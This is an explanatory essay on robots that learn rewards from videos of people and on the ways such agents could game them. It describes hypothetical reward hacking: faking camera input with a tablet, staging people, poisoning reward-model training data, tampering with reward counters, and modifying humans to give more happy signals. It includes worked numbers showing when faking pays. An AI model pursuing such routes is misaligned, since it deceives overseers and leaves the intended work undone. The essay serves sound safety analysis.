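# When an AI that learns its reward from videos of people makes the videos itself

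## How can an AI learn a reward from watching people?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone else doing it. The records can be logs of motor commands or plain video of people cooking, wiping counters and putting things away. Some methods train the system to copy what the person did. Others use the recordings to create a score for how well a task is going, then train the system to find behaviour that scores highly. With this second approach, designers don't have to specify what they want in numbers. But because the recordings define the system's goal, it is unclear whether the system will try to bring about what they show or just produce more recordings like them.

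### The agent, the score and the table

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a number. The *agent* is the program that chooses actions, together with its body if it has one. Its *policy* is the rule that maps its situation to an action. The *reward* is the number, and it arrives either at every step or once at the end of an attempt. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

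$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. The formula doesn't include the actual objective that roboticists have in mind. Lee and colleagues note that roboticists must specify the reward so that the policy with the highest total achieves that objective.

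The *state* is how the world is, and the *observation* is what the agent's sensors report. A plate hidden behind a fruit bowl is part of the state, but it isn't part of the observation if the camera can't see it. Theorists commonly compute the reward from the state. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, object that in the real world the reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that something can corrupt the observation. They write the reward at time $t$ as $r_t = R_t(o_t)$, a function of the observation $o_t$.

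The designers of an imaginary home robot want the table cleared and the dishes in the sink. They collect clips of people clearing tables and use them to train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores observations. The function takes footage from the robot's camera and returns a number near 1 when the last few seconds look like somebody clearing a table, and near 0 when they don't. The robot chooses its movements to raise this number. Such chores are within reach of current research. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) covers skills learned from first-person human video, and its hardware tests include wiping a counter and folding a cloth.

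When a designer writes a reward by hand, the AI can earn it in ways the designer didn't intend. A robot given one point for each object no longer on the table can score by sweeping the crockery onto the floor. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain that designers usually start with a simple proxy, see the agent find an easy but unintended way to get a high score, add a more complicated requirement, and repeat the process. They attribute the trend towards learning the reward from people to this cycle.

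### Copying without a reward

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy a demonstrator without learning a reward. The designers take a fixed dataset of situations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took in it, and train the policy to predict the action from the situation. The training signal is the prediction error, which doesn't depend on whether the table ends up clear. If the person reached left for a cup and the policy predicted a reach to the right, training shifts the policy towards the left.

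Behavioral cloning, which trains an agent to predict what a person would do next, tends to need a lot of data. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) attributes this to compounding errors. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation slightly unlike those in the dataset, where its next prediction is a little worse, which takes it further from the dataset.

A second difficulty is that video does not record actions, meaning control signals such as motor commands. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, point out that a method which requires actions therefore cannot use the vast amount of video online. One way round this, which Torabi and colleagues had proposed earlier, is to let the agent experiment on its own until it has learned which action leads from one state to the next. It then infers the demonstrator's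 missing actions and learns to copy them. But a robot arm and a human arm have different actions available, so even a good guess at what a person's muscles did while clearing a table would still need translating for a robot.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding the best behaviour for a given reward. The designers start with behaviour, usually recorded as trajectories (successive states and actions), and look for a reward that would make it the best choice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who supplies routes through a city. A cloned policy would learn the turns, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to find what made the routes good, which might be a short travel time or avoiding an awkward junction. A robot could then apply the same standard on streets where the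 expert never drove.

In the version that Ho and Ermon start from, the algorithm looks for a cost $c$, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

$$\max_{c}\Big(\min_{\pi}\,-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]$$

The last term is the average cost of the expert's behaviour. The bracket is the lowest cost that any other policy can achieve, with a bonus $H$ for randomness, which discourages the policy from favouring some actions over others unless doing so lowers the cost. The whole expression is large when the expert's behaviour has a low cost and the cost of the best alternative is still high. Algorithms usually maximise it with two nested loops, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. The inner loop runs reinforcement learning to find good behaviour under the current guess at the reward. The outer loop adjusts the guess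 to bring that behaviour closer to the expert's, using the remaining gap between them as the training signal.

The algorithm produces a reward function, and the designers then train a policy on it. Several different rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats as inherent in the problem. The algorithm can infer a reward over states if the records of behaviour contain them. If the records are video, someone must first recover the states from the frames, or the reward will be a function of the frames.

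### Rewarding resemblance

If the aim is only to behave like the expert, inferring a reward first looks like a detour, and an expensive one, since each pass of the outer loop contains a whole reinforcement-learning problem. Ho and Ermon's alternative, adversarial imitation, trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a *discriminator*, a classifier $D$ that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair looks like the agent's and low if it looks like the expert's. Each round has three steps:

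1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm stores the states and actions.
2. An update to $D$ moves its output up on the agent's pairs and down on the expert's.
3. An update to the policy lowers the expected value of $\log D(s,a)$, which is the same as treating $-\log D(s,a)$ as a reward.

With natural logarithms, a movement that the discriminator $D$ scores at 0.9 earns a reward of about 0.11, and one that it scores at 0.1 earns about 2.30. This pushes the policy towards movements that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert's. If training succeeds completely, the agent visits the same situations as the expert and takes the same actions in them, in the same proportions, and $D$ can do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

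This is an *imitation reward*, a reward for producing behaviour or observations that resemble the demonstrations. Unlike the reward produced by inverse reinforcement learning, it comes from a discriminator that changes from round to round, and nobody need extract a stable description of the task from that discriminator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) says that the policy is rewarded for confusing the discriminator, and that rewards learned this way might not correspond to a true reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, puts the two approaches in separate categories because inverse reinforcement learning traditionally aims to recover the reward explicitly.

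The method imitates well, at least in simulation. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine physics-based control tasks. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. The experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on the true cost of each task, so the results are weak evidence of how the method copes with people, who are less consistent.

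Torabi and colleagues adapted the method to recordings without actions. Their discriminator compares the imitator's transitions from one state to the next with the demonstrator's. In the version for raw video, it compares stacks of three consecutive greyscale frames, so resemblance is between pictures. The imitator performed worse than the demonstrator, an agent trained on low-level state features, but matched an agent trained on images with the true reward. Torabi and colleagues suspect that the imitator fell short of the demonstrator because images show only part of the state.

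### Scoring the video directly

The table-clearing robot belongs to a fourth group of methods, in which the designers train a reward model on recordings and then give it to the agent as a scoring function. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 robotic reward models that draw on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. Some of these reward models estimate whether a task succeeded, while others estimate how far along it is or which of two attempts was better, and their training signals differ accordingly.

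The easiest signal to get is how far into a recording each frame appears. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes taking 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelling them with progress from 0.0 to 1.0, so that a later frame always counts as further along. The recordings come from 24 sources, two of which are first-person footage of people handling objects. Nobody has to annotate the frames, and it is reasonable to assume that progress rises with time in successful demonstrations. But a popular test of such models checks only whether later frames of a successful demonstration get higher scores, and Liang and colleagues observe that any score that rises with time will pass.

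A second signal is a grade for the whole attempt. Lee and colleagues trained a model on 45,000 robot episodes to watch an attempt and rate it from 1 to 5. Most robot datasets consist largely of successes, so they created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. In simulation, the accuracy of the reward models correlated with the quality of the policies (0.83). On a real robot, their model trained better policies than a large commercial model did, though human-provided rewards worked better still. This is decent evidence that a video score can teach a robot something useful. But the two tricks change only the instruction or the length of the clip, so neither produces a video in which an unfinished job looks finished. Liang and colleagues state that, in general, a model that judges attempts can reject only the kinds of failed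 ending that its negative examples cover.

The closest relative of the table-clearing robot is a system by Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*. Their reward model takes two videos and estimates whether both show the same task. They trained it on a large public collection of clips of people handling objects, plus a small number of robot recordings, pushing the output towards 1 for pairs with the same task label and towards 0 for the rest. To set the robot a task, an operator supplies one video of a person doing it. The robot then proceeds as follows:

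1. It samples many candidate sequences of movements.
2. A separate network, a video prediction model, generates the frames that the camera would record under each candidate.
3. The reward model scores each set of predicted frames against the human's video.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

Adding the human clips raised task success in unfamiliar settings by 15 to 20 percentage points over training on robot data alone, and the system also worked on a physical arm with a single human demonstration. Chen and colleagues define the "state" mathematically as the camera image, a common simplification in robotics. For the table-clearing robot, this would mean that the state leaves out any difference in the room that doesn't change the image, such as a plate hidden behind the fruit bowl or a screen playing a clip where the table should be.

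Behavioural cloning is the only one of the four methods that gives the agent no reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, adversarial imitation and direct video scoring all supply one, but they don't all use it at the same time. A policy trained by adversarial imitation is shaped by the reward during training but can then run without the discriminator that supplied it. The system of Chen and colleagues computes the score whenever it plans, so the score keeps guiding its actions for as long as it runs. The table-clearing robot works the same way. The methods can also be combined. In their simulations, Lee and colleagues took a policy pretrained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning, so a robot that started as a clone may well have a reward by the time it works in a kitchen.

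### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

Majha and colleagues trace the term *wireheading* to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which an electrode in a rodent's brain stimulated "reward" directly. An AI wireheads when it takes control of a measurement of its goal instead of achieving the goal, although authors disagree about how broadly to use the word. The table-clearing robot's goal is a cleared table, and the measurement is the score that the reward model gives to the camera's footage.

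## Why would the agent make its own videos?

The table-clearing robot's reward depends on the table only by way of the camera. Write $s$ for the state of the room and $g$ for everything that turns a room into footage: the lighting, the lens and whatever stands in front of the lens. The camera delivers the observation $o = g(s)$, the reward model $R$ turns that into a number, and the robot's reward is $R(g(s))$. The failure comes about in four steps:

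1. In the training data, every clip that scores near 1 comes from a room where somebody really cleared a table.
2. Two descriptions therefore fit the high scores equally well: "somebody has cleared a table" and "the camera has received footage that looks like somebody clearing a table". The data contain no clip on which the two disagree.
3. The robot gains a way to make such footage without clearing anything, for instance by playing a clip on a tablet in front of its camera. The room is now in a state $s'$, with dirty plates on the table, but $g(s')$ resembles the footage in the training set.
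4. The robot compares the two courses of action by their total scores and takes the one that earns more.

This is *substitution*, which means producing observations that score well in place of the events they ought to show. If the two observations are identical, then $R(g(s')) = R(g(s))$ whatever function $R$ is, so neither more data nor a larger network can help. A real tablet has edges and glare, and a reward model could learn to give it a lower score, but only if something in its training taught it to. Lee and colleagues created failed attempts using methods that never put a screen in the picture, so the score a screen gets depends on how the network happens to generalise.

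### A hundred steps, with and without a screen

Some invented figures show how lopsided the comparison in the last step can be. Suppose that the robot works for 100 steps and that somebody lays the table again after every attempt. Clearing it takes 10 steps and succeeds 6 times in 10. A success scores 0.9 once, at the end, and a failure scores nothing. Ten attempts fit into the time, so the expected total is

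$$10 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 5.4$$

Alternatively, the robot spends 20 steps fetching a tablet, propping it up in front of the camera and loading some footage. In each of the remaining 80 steps it presents one finished clip, which scores 0.98:

$$80 \times 0.98 = 78.4$$

The clip scores a little higher than clearing a real table because the robot can pick its best footage, while a real table comes with bad light and half-hidden plates. But most of the difference in total reward comes from how often the robot can get a reward each way. The reward model responds to the last few seconds of footage, and a bare table with nobody near it doesn't look like somebody clearing a table. After clearing a real table, the robot must wait for more dishes before it can get another reward, whereas the tablet can show the end of a table being cleared at every step.

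If the set-up takes $k$ steps, the screen earns more than clearing tables when $0.98\,(100-k) > 5.4$, so the set-up can take up to about 94 of the 100 steps. Making the robot better at clearing tables hardly matters, because even a robot that never failed would earn only 9.0. Slowing the clips down matters more. If each clip had to run for 10 steps, as long as a real clearing, the screen would earn 7.84 after a 20-step set-up, and it would earn less than clearing tables if the set-up took more than 40 steps. With the original timing, the designers could also remove the incentive by getting the reward model to score the screen below about 0.07.

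The robot need not be confident that the trick will work, either. Suppose that it gives the tablet a probability $p$ of fooling the reward model, and that after a failed try it goes back to clearing tables for the remaining 80 steps, which earns 4.32. The gamble pays if

$$78.4\,p + 4.32\,(1-p) > 5.4$$

and that holds for any $p$ above about 1.5 per cent.

This assumes that the robot considers the screen as an option. The system of Chen and colleagues never considers it if no sampled sequence of movements includes fetching a tablet, or if the video prediction model can't generate what the tablet would display. A robot that learns by trial and error would have to try the screen by chance at least once. The job must also be long enough to make up for the set-up time. If the set-up takes 20 steps, clearing tables still earns more reward in a job of 21 steps, but the screen earns more in a job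 of 22. A robot that is clumsy or plans only a short way ahead can therefore clear tables for years under the same reward that would lead a more capable robot to use the tablet.

### Happy people, or videos of happy people

The designers of the robot in this example fixed its reward as a function of camera footage, and the robot maximises that function. A more sophisticated AI might instead treat the recordings as evidence about what people want and infer a goal from them. It would then have several *candidate rewards*, which are reward functions that all fit the same training data.

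In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Filan (2022) interviewed Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, about an AI trained on videos of happy people, perhaps with videos of sad people marked as worth less. The AI could learn a reward for more happy people or for more videos of happy people. If it adopts the second, it fills the universe with such videos, which Armstrong calls the standard way for this sort of training to go wrong.

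Armstrong ranks the hypothesis about videos above the one about happiness, even though the two agree on every example. In an online question-and-answer session, he described the videos reading as "more compatible with the training that we have given it", and he told Filan that it always explains the training data best because it fits them perfectly. Any clip in which a miserable person smiled for the camera is an exception to the happiness hypothesis, but not to the videos hypothesis, because the data are themselves videos.

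But Armstrong doesn't think the candidate about people is far behind. An AI with a decent model of the world already has some notion that humans exist, are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, and show it in their faces. The videos fit that notion much more easily than they fit share prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved. His proposed remedy, to have the AI generate both candidates and pursue both, is based on it.

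He also described a toy version of the problem. The training images showed smiling faces with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". The AI then gained the ability to change the text on the images it produced, and it made unsmiling faces captioned "happy". Because expression and caption had matched in every training image, the AI had no reason to prefer the face to the caption, and the caption was the part it could edit.

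The same ambiguity arises when the evidence is a reward signal instead of a video. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that receives a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies its operators, and has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that", because whenever a good event led to a reward, somebody also sent that reward.

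### The strawberry and the webcam

The rest of this subject relies on a distinction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. He imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is by holding up objects to its webcam. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean the object causing the image, but the AI could instead learn that it means the arrangement of pixels. The AI would then have a *sensory goal*, a goal about what it observes, and could achieve it by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. An AI with a *causal goal*, a goal about whatever in the world causes the observation, would have to get a real strawberry.

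Yudkowsky presents this as an open problem and describes a small demonstration of a solution. The algorithm would have a causal model of its surroundings and could form concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data. It would also be able to fake its own input. The demonstration would succeed if the algorithm still pursued the real object. A test can't distinguish the two goals unless the agent has an opportunity to fake its input, so watching the robot clear tables in a laboratory without screens reveals little about which goal it has.

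Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives a longer argument for why training might favour the wrong concept. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of the webcam. A second person watches and presses a button when she believes there is a strawberry there. A chain of causes leads to each label. A farm grows the strawberry, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, judges what it is and presses the button. The designers want the AI to pick out one link near the start of this chain, but the labels come from the last link.

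Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A theory about strawberries can't explain that label, but a theory about whatever makes the button go down explains both the scarf and the ordinary cases, since strawberries also make the button go down. Yudkowsky concludes that concepts further down the chain classify the training data better, if the AI is clever enough to model those parts of the chain. An AI that only later understands the button-presser's psychology could behave well throughout its development and then shift to the better-fitting concept.

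Letting the AI test its guess by experiment makes the problem worse. To find out whether the goal is a strawberry or anything that convinces the person who presses the button, it could put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal. She presses the button, and the plastic strawberry becomes a confirmed example of the goal. If the AI presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the label is also positive. Both experiments get positive labels because the AI has interfered with the process that produces them.

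In the robot's case, a person decides to clear a table and moves the dishes, a camera records this, and the video is saved with a label. If one contributor filmed himself miming the job at a table that was already bare, and the clip went into the dataset as a success, the label could be explained by the footage the camera received but not by somebody having cleared a table.

The argument is weaker if the learner favours simplicity as well as fit. A theory of one person's psychology is far more complicated than a theory of strawberries, so a learner that penalises complexity may accept the simpler concept even if it leaves a scarf unexplained. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and doesn't think the problem is impossible for machine learning, though he worries that the suppressed concept would return in another form as the AI grew more capable. Simplicity offers less protection with video, because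 for a network that takes in pixels and has no model of the room, "footage like this" is both the better fit and the simpler concept. The network would need a model of the world, of the kind Armstrong has in mind, for "a person cleared the table" to be simple to express.

### Four forms of substitution

Yudkowsky's picture in front of the webcam and Armstrong's universe of videos are different failures, and two more belong beside them.

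In the robot example, the footage only needs to reach the agent's own camera. One tablet is enough, and the robot gains nothing from a second one that its camera never faces. If the designers or the reward model could detect the tablet, that would deal with this form of the problem, at least until the robot found a better fake.

An AI that wants more videos of happy people has reason to make as many as it can, even if its own sensors never detect them. In Yudkowsky's terms this is a causal goal, because the videos are objects in the world, but training has taught the AI to value the wrong ones. Better sensors would not help, since the AI would already perceive the videos accurately. "Wireheading" describes this only loosely, because an AI could mass-produce videos without taking control of any measurement.

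If the reward model is still learning while the robot works, the robot can also add its own videos to the training data and so change what will score well later.

The remaining form uses real people. The robot pays a neighbour to lay and clear the same table all afternoon, and films him. There is no screen, and every frame accurately records a person clearing a table, but the usual reason for clearing it is missing. This form is harder to rule out by inspecting the footage, because nothing in it is false.

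Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives two examples that show the difference between faking a measurement and forcing the measured event to happen. A user asks an AI to improve his fitness, and its reward depends on his heart rate, sleep and step count. The AI could attach his step counter to a paint shaker, or it could force him to exercise without end, in which case the count would be accurate. Byrnes is replying to the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver had suggested that an AI could use people's signals of happiness and distress as feedback and adjust its behaviour when it upset them. Byrnes objects that such an AI could get more reward by forcing people to give more happy signals, or by altering people so that they give more.

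### Hibbard's smiling faces

Hibbard (2001) made a similar suggestion in *Super-intelligent Machines*, nearly a quarter of a century before Silver. He argued that laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots are too ambiguous to constrain a very intelligent machine, and that designers should give it emotions instead. They would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more powerful machines as their source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they aren't. This is effectively a reward model trained on recordings of people. Hibbard did foresee one problem, which was that a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people.

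Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a reward, and that the system would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard answered in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that intelligence means having a model of the world and using it to predict long-term effects. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn to associate happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and would try to promote those. As an example, he said that happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but his model of the world has never led him to consider replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

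Three years later, the imagined fakes had become molecular pictures of smiley faces, and Hibbard (2006) argued differently in *Two draft papers*. He said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions more accurate than any person, and that such a recogniser would not mistake a molecular drawing for a face. He added that he had revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would never stop learning to recognise happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it recognised.

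Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* with a thought experiment. An AI learns the category "smile" from a few smiles contrasted with frowns, cats, boats and cars. Later it encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. The training data fit both a rule that counts the molecular faces as smiles and a rule that doesn't, so the AI's choice depends on how it generalises. A person would immediately reject the molecular faces, but would be using values that the training examples didn't convey. Under the revised proposal, the AI could mass-produce things that resemble programmers expressing agreement.

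Hibbard is right about crude fakes, since a good recogniser trained on suitable examples would reject a drawing. Yudkowsky therefore also supposes, for the sake of argument, a perfect recogniser that accepts exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get those expressions only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can fix a real face in a permanent smile and make copies. The appeal to a world model doesn't answer this. Knowing what makes people happy helps a machine predict smiles, but if it is rewarded for the smile, it can use the same knowledge to find easier ways to get one. Hibbard's remark about his wife supports his side better than his argument does, because it describes a learner whose values began with sounds and touch and became attached to a person.

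Hibbard later conceded part of the case. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he accepted that the AI would increase its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces, which he now considered moot. The error he admitted involves real people whom the AI has changed, so it belongs in the same category as the paid neighbour and the forced exercise, and recognizing human faces accurately would not prevent it.

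### The delusion box

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about a machine that neither had specified. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the question mathematical. Its agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and always takes the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run these agents, but the idealisation is useful here because it rules out poor reasoning as the cause of a failure.

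Between the agent and the world they place a *delusion box*, a device that can rewrite the agent's input before the agent receives it. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

where the agent's action $a_t$ includes the program $d$ that the box will run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The tablet in front of the robot's camera is a crude box of this kind. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use it.

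The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without the box. It will use the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For a robot that earns 0.054 per step by clearing tables, as in the example above, the threshold is about 51 per cent. This is much higher than the 1.5 per cent for the tablet because the inequality rests on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the agent full reward in any world without a box.

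The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal, and that value halves with each step of delay. Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of observations alone, so the agent programs the box to play the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If that sequence has length $m$ and real success takes $n$ actions, the agent turns to the box by the time $P > 2^{m-n}$. If convincing footage takes 3 steps and real clearing takes 10, the threshold is 1 in 128.

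The prediction-seeking agent earns utility by guessing its next input correctly, so it sets the box to output something monotonous, which is easier to predict than the world. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box. It values observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment, and a sequence it programmed itself rules out very few, so it learns more by observing the world.

When the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box, it only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to their surroundings. The table-clearing robot is like the goal-seeking agent because its score comes from the picture, and a tablet that fills the picture also hides the room.

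Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and don't claim full proofs. For the knowledge-seeking agent, the argument covers an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI, but it would be a poor choice for clearing a kitchen table because its utility doesn't depend on whether the table is clear. Their model also lets agents use the box without effort, whereas a robot has to find a tablet and carry it across the room. Each of the four agents computes its utility from its history of actions and observations, so none of them has a causal goal in Yudkowsky's sense.

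## How does this differ from reward tampering?

The table-clearing robot could break into the computer that runs the reward model and change the program, instead of propping a tablet in front of its camera. Theorists have a remedy for this kind of tampering. Whether it would also work against the tablet trick depends on how much the two failures have in common, and the published definitions of "reward tampering" and "wireheading" differ on that.

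### Exploiting the process or changing it

In a comment on Armstrong's post *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, said he had moved away from the word "wireheading". His broadest category is reward hacking, in which the reward an agent observes differs from how well it has done the task. He divides this into reward gaming and reward tampering. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward without changing that process. In *reward tampering*, the agent changes the process, which it can do by interfering with the reward function, the observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback.

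*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward function tampering from input tampering. Reward function tampering covers changes to the program that computes the reward, to its output or to the feedback that trains it. Input tampering leaves the program alone but feeds it false information about the world. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

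The tablet looks like a plain case of input tampering, but the definition needs some care to include it. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the state turns into an observation. The agent tampers if it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range that the designers intended. Turning its head changes what the robot sees, but designers expect a robot to turn its head. The difficulty is that a camera records whatever is in front of it, and this is as true after the robot picks up the tablet as before. If the state includes the tablet, the relation between state and footage hasn't changed at all. Everitt and colleagues mention this very case, a picture in front of the camera, and they therefore define the relation in terms of the features of the state that matter to the task. For the robot, the feature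 that matters is whether the table is clear. Once the tablet is up, the footage no longer depends on the table, so the robot has tampered with the input.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses a definition that has the same difficulty. Under this definition, an action is task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state, and an agent wireheads if it affects the observation in some other way. But a tablet is an object in the room, and raising it changes the state of the room, so on a literal reading the robot is focused on its task. The definition works well in the paper's own experiments because a language model grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward, with no physical scene in between where it could hold up a tablet.

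Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, because the input is false but the reward function works as it did before. Other kinds of gaming involve no false input. For example, an AI that has adopted a reward for the number of videos of happy people in the world might fill the world with them. Its reward function would count the videos correctly, and the designers' mistake would be in what it counts.

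The robot that pays a neighbour to lay and clear the table all afternoon is harder to classify. If the task is only that somebody clears the table, the footage is accurate and the robot is gaming. If the task is to clear up after the household's meals, the staged clearing breaks the link between the meals and the footage, so the robot is tampering with its input. The classification depends on which features the designers had in mind, and they may never have decided.

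### Barometers, domes and carbon dioxide

Armstrong kept the word "wireheading" and looked for a definition that would fit the cases people already use it for. His main example is an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. He counts it as wireheading if the AI:

- rewrites its internal reward counter, or the input to the wire that feeds it;
- threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire;
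- takes over the world's barometers and sets them to show high pressure;
- builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air.

But if the AI raises the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, Armstrong says it has failed badly without clearly wireheading. It has changed the whole atmosphere, as the designers asked, but not in a way anyone would want.

Armstrong concludes from these cases that an agent wireheads when it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards its goal. The channel is supposed to measure the goal, but no longer does so after the manipulation. "Narrow" means that the measuring system is much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer or the air in a small dome is much smaller than the atmosphere. Everitt translated this into his own terms as "tampering with goal measurement".

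The dome closely resembles the paid neighbour. The barometer correctly reports high pressure inside the dome, just as the camera correctly records the neighbour clearing the table. In both cases the agent produces what the sensor is meant to detect, but only where the sensor is. By Armstrong's definition the robot is therefore wireheading, even if it would count as gaming under Everitt's scheme.

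Armstrong admits that the boundary is blurred. Domes could grow until they merged into one dome around the planet, which he wouldn't count as wireheading, so some sizes in between must be ambiguous. A commenter on the post objected that this doesn't show a real continuum, because a small change in what an agent values can produce a sudden change in its best plan. The commenter claimed that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes.

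The objection, which implies that ambiguous cases are rare, isn't convincing. "Average air pressure within ten kilometres of a barometer" is a simple goal, and an agent pursuing it would have reason to build domes of roughly that size. Intermediate cases are even easier to find when the robot stages scenes with people, because it could hire one neighbour, a street or a whole city to clear tables in front of cameras. Hiring the whole city would reorganise daily life on too large a scale to count as narrow.

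### Is a world full of videos "narrow"?

Armstrong's example of an AI that makes videos of happy people may not fit his definition. If scale is the test, filling the universe with such videos is closer to the carbon dioxide example than to the barometer example, because the AI changes the world on the same scale as the goal its designers intended, which was to make people happy.

However, Armstrong sometimes uses "narrow" to mean that a channel captures few of the things the designers care about, rather than that it is physically small. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because the game contains little besides driving around and hitting targets. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent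 found a similar trick in SimCity, where the score reflects taxes, population, amenities and much else. Videos of happy people are narrow in this sense, however many there are, because they preserve only the look of happiness.

His later writing suggests that he does include the example. In *Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding* (2022), he says we can anticipate the choice between happy people and videos of them because we know about wireheading. This fits the definition only if breadth is the test.

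Whether something counts as wireheading also depends on what the designers wanted. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), Armstrong describes an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and tricks the tester into pressing it. This is wireheading if the designers wanted an honest test. But the same software, behaving the same way, has done what they wanted if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector they want to get rid of. Similarly, a robot that produces convincing footage of people clearing tables has failed if its designers wanted the tables in a kitchen cleared, but not if they wanted footage for a film studio.

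### Where the clip enters

The table below applies Everitt's scheme and Armstrong's definition to six ways of raising the score without doing the intended job.

| What the agent does | What it changes | Gaming or tampering? | Control of a narrow channel? | Does the reward function stay intact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the reward counter | The number, after the reward function has computed it | Reward function tampering, through the output | Yes | The code does, but its output no longer counts |
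| Edits the reward model | The function that scores the footage | Reward function tampering | Yes | No |
| Shows the camera a clip | The link between the table and the footage | Input tampering, which is also a variety of gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Fills the world with clips | The world at large | Gaming | Not if narrow means small; yes if it means capturing little of the goal | Yes |
| Adds clips to the training data | The examples that train the reward model | Reward function tampering, through the feedback | Yes | Only until the next update |
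| Stages people | Real events in front of the camera | Gaming, if the task is only that somebody clears the table | Yes for one neighbour, doubtful for a whole city | Yes |

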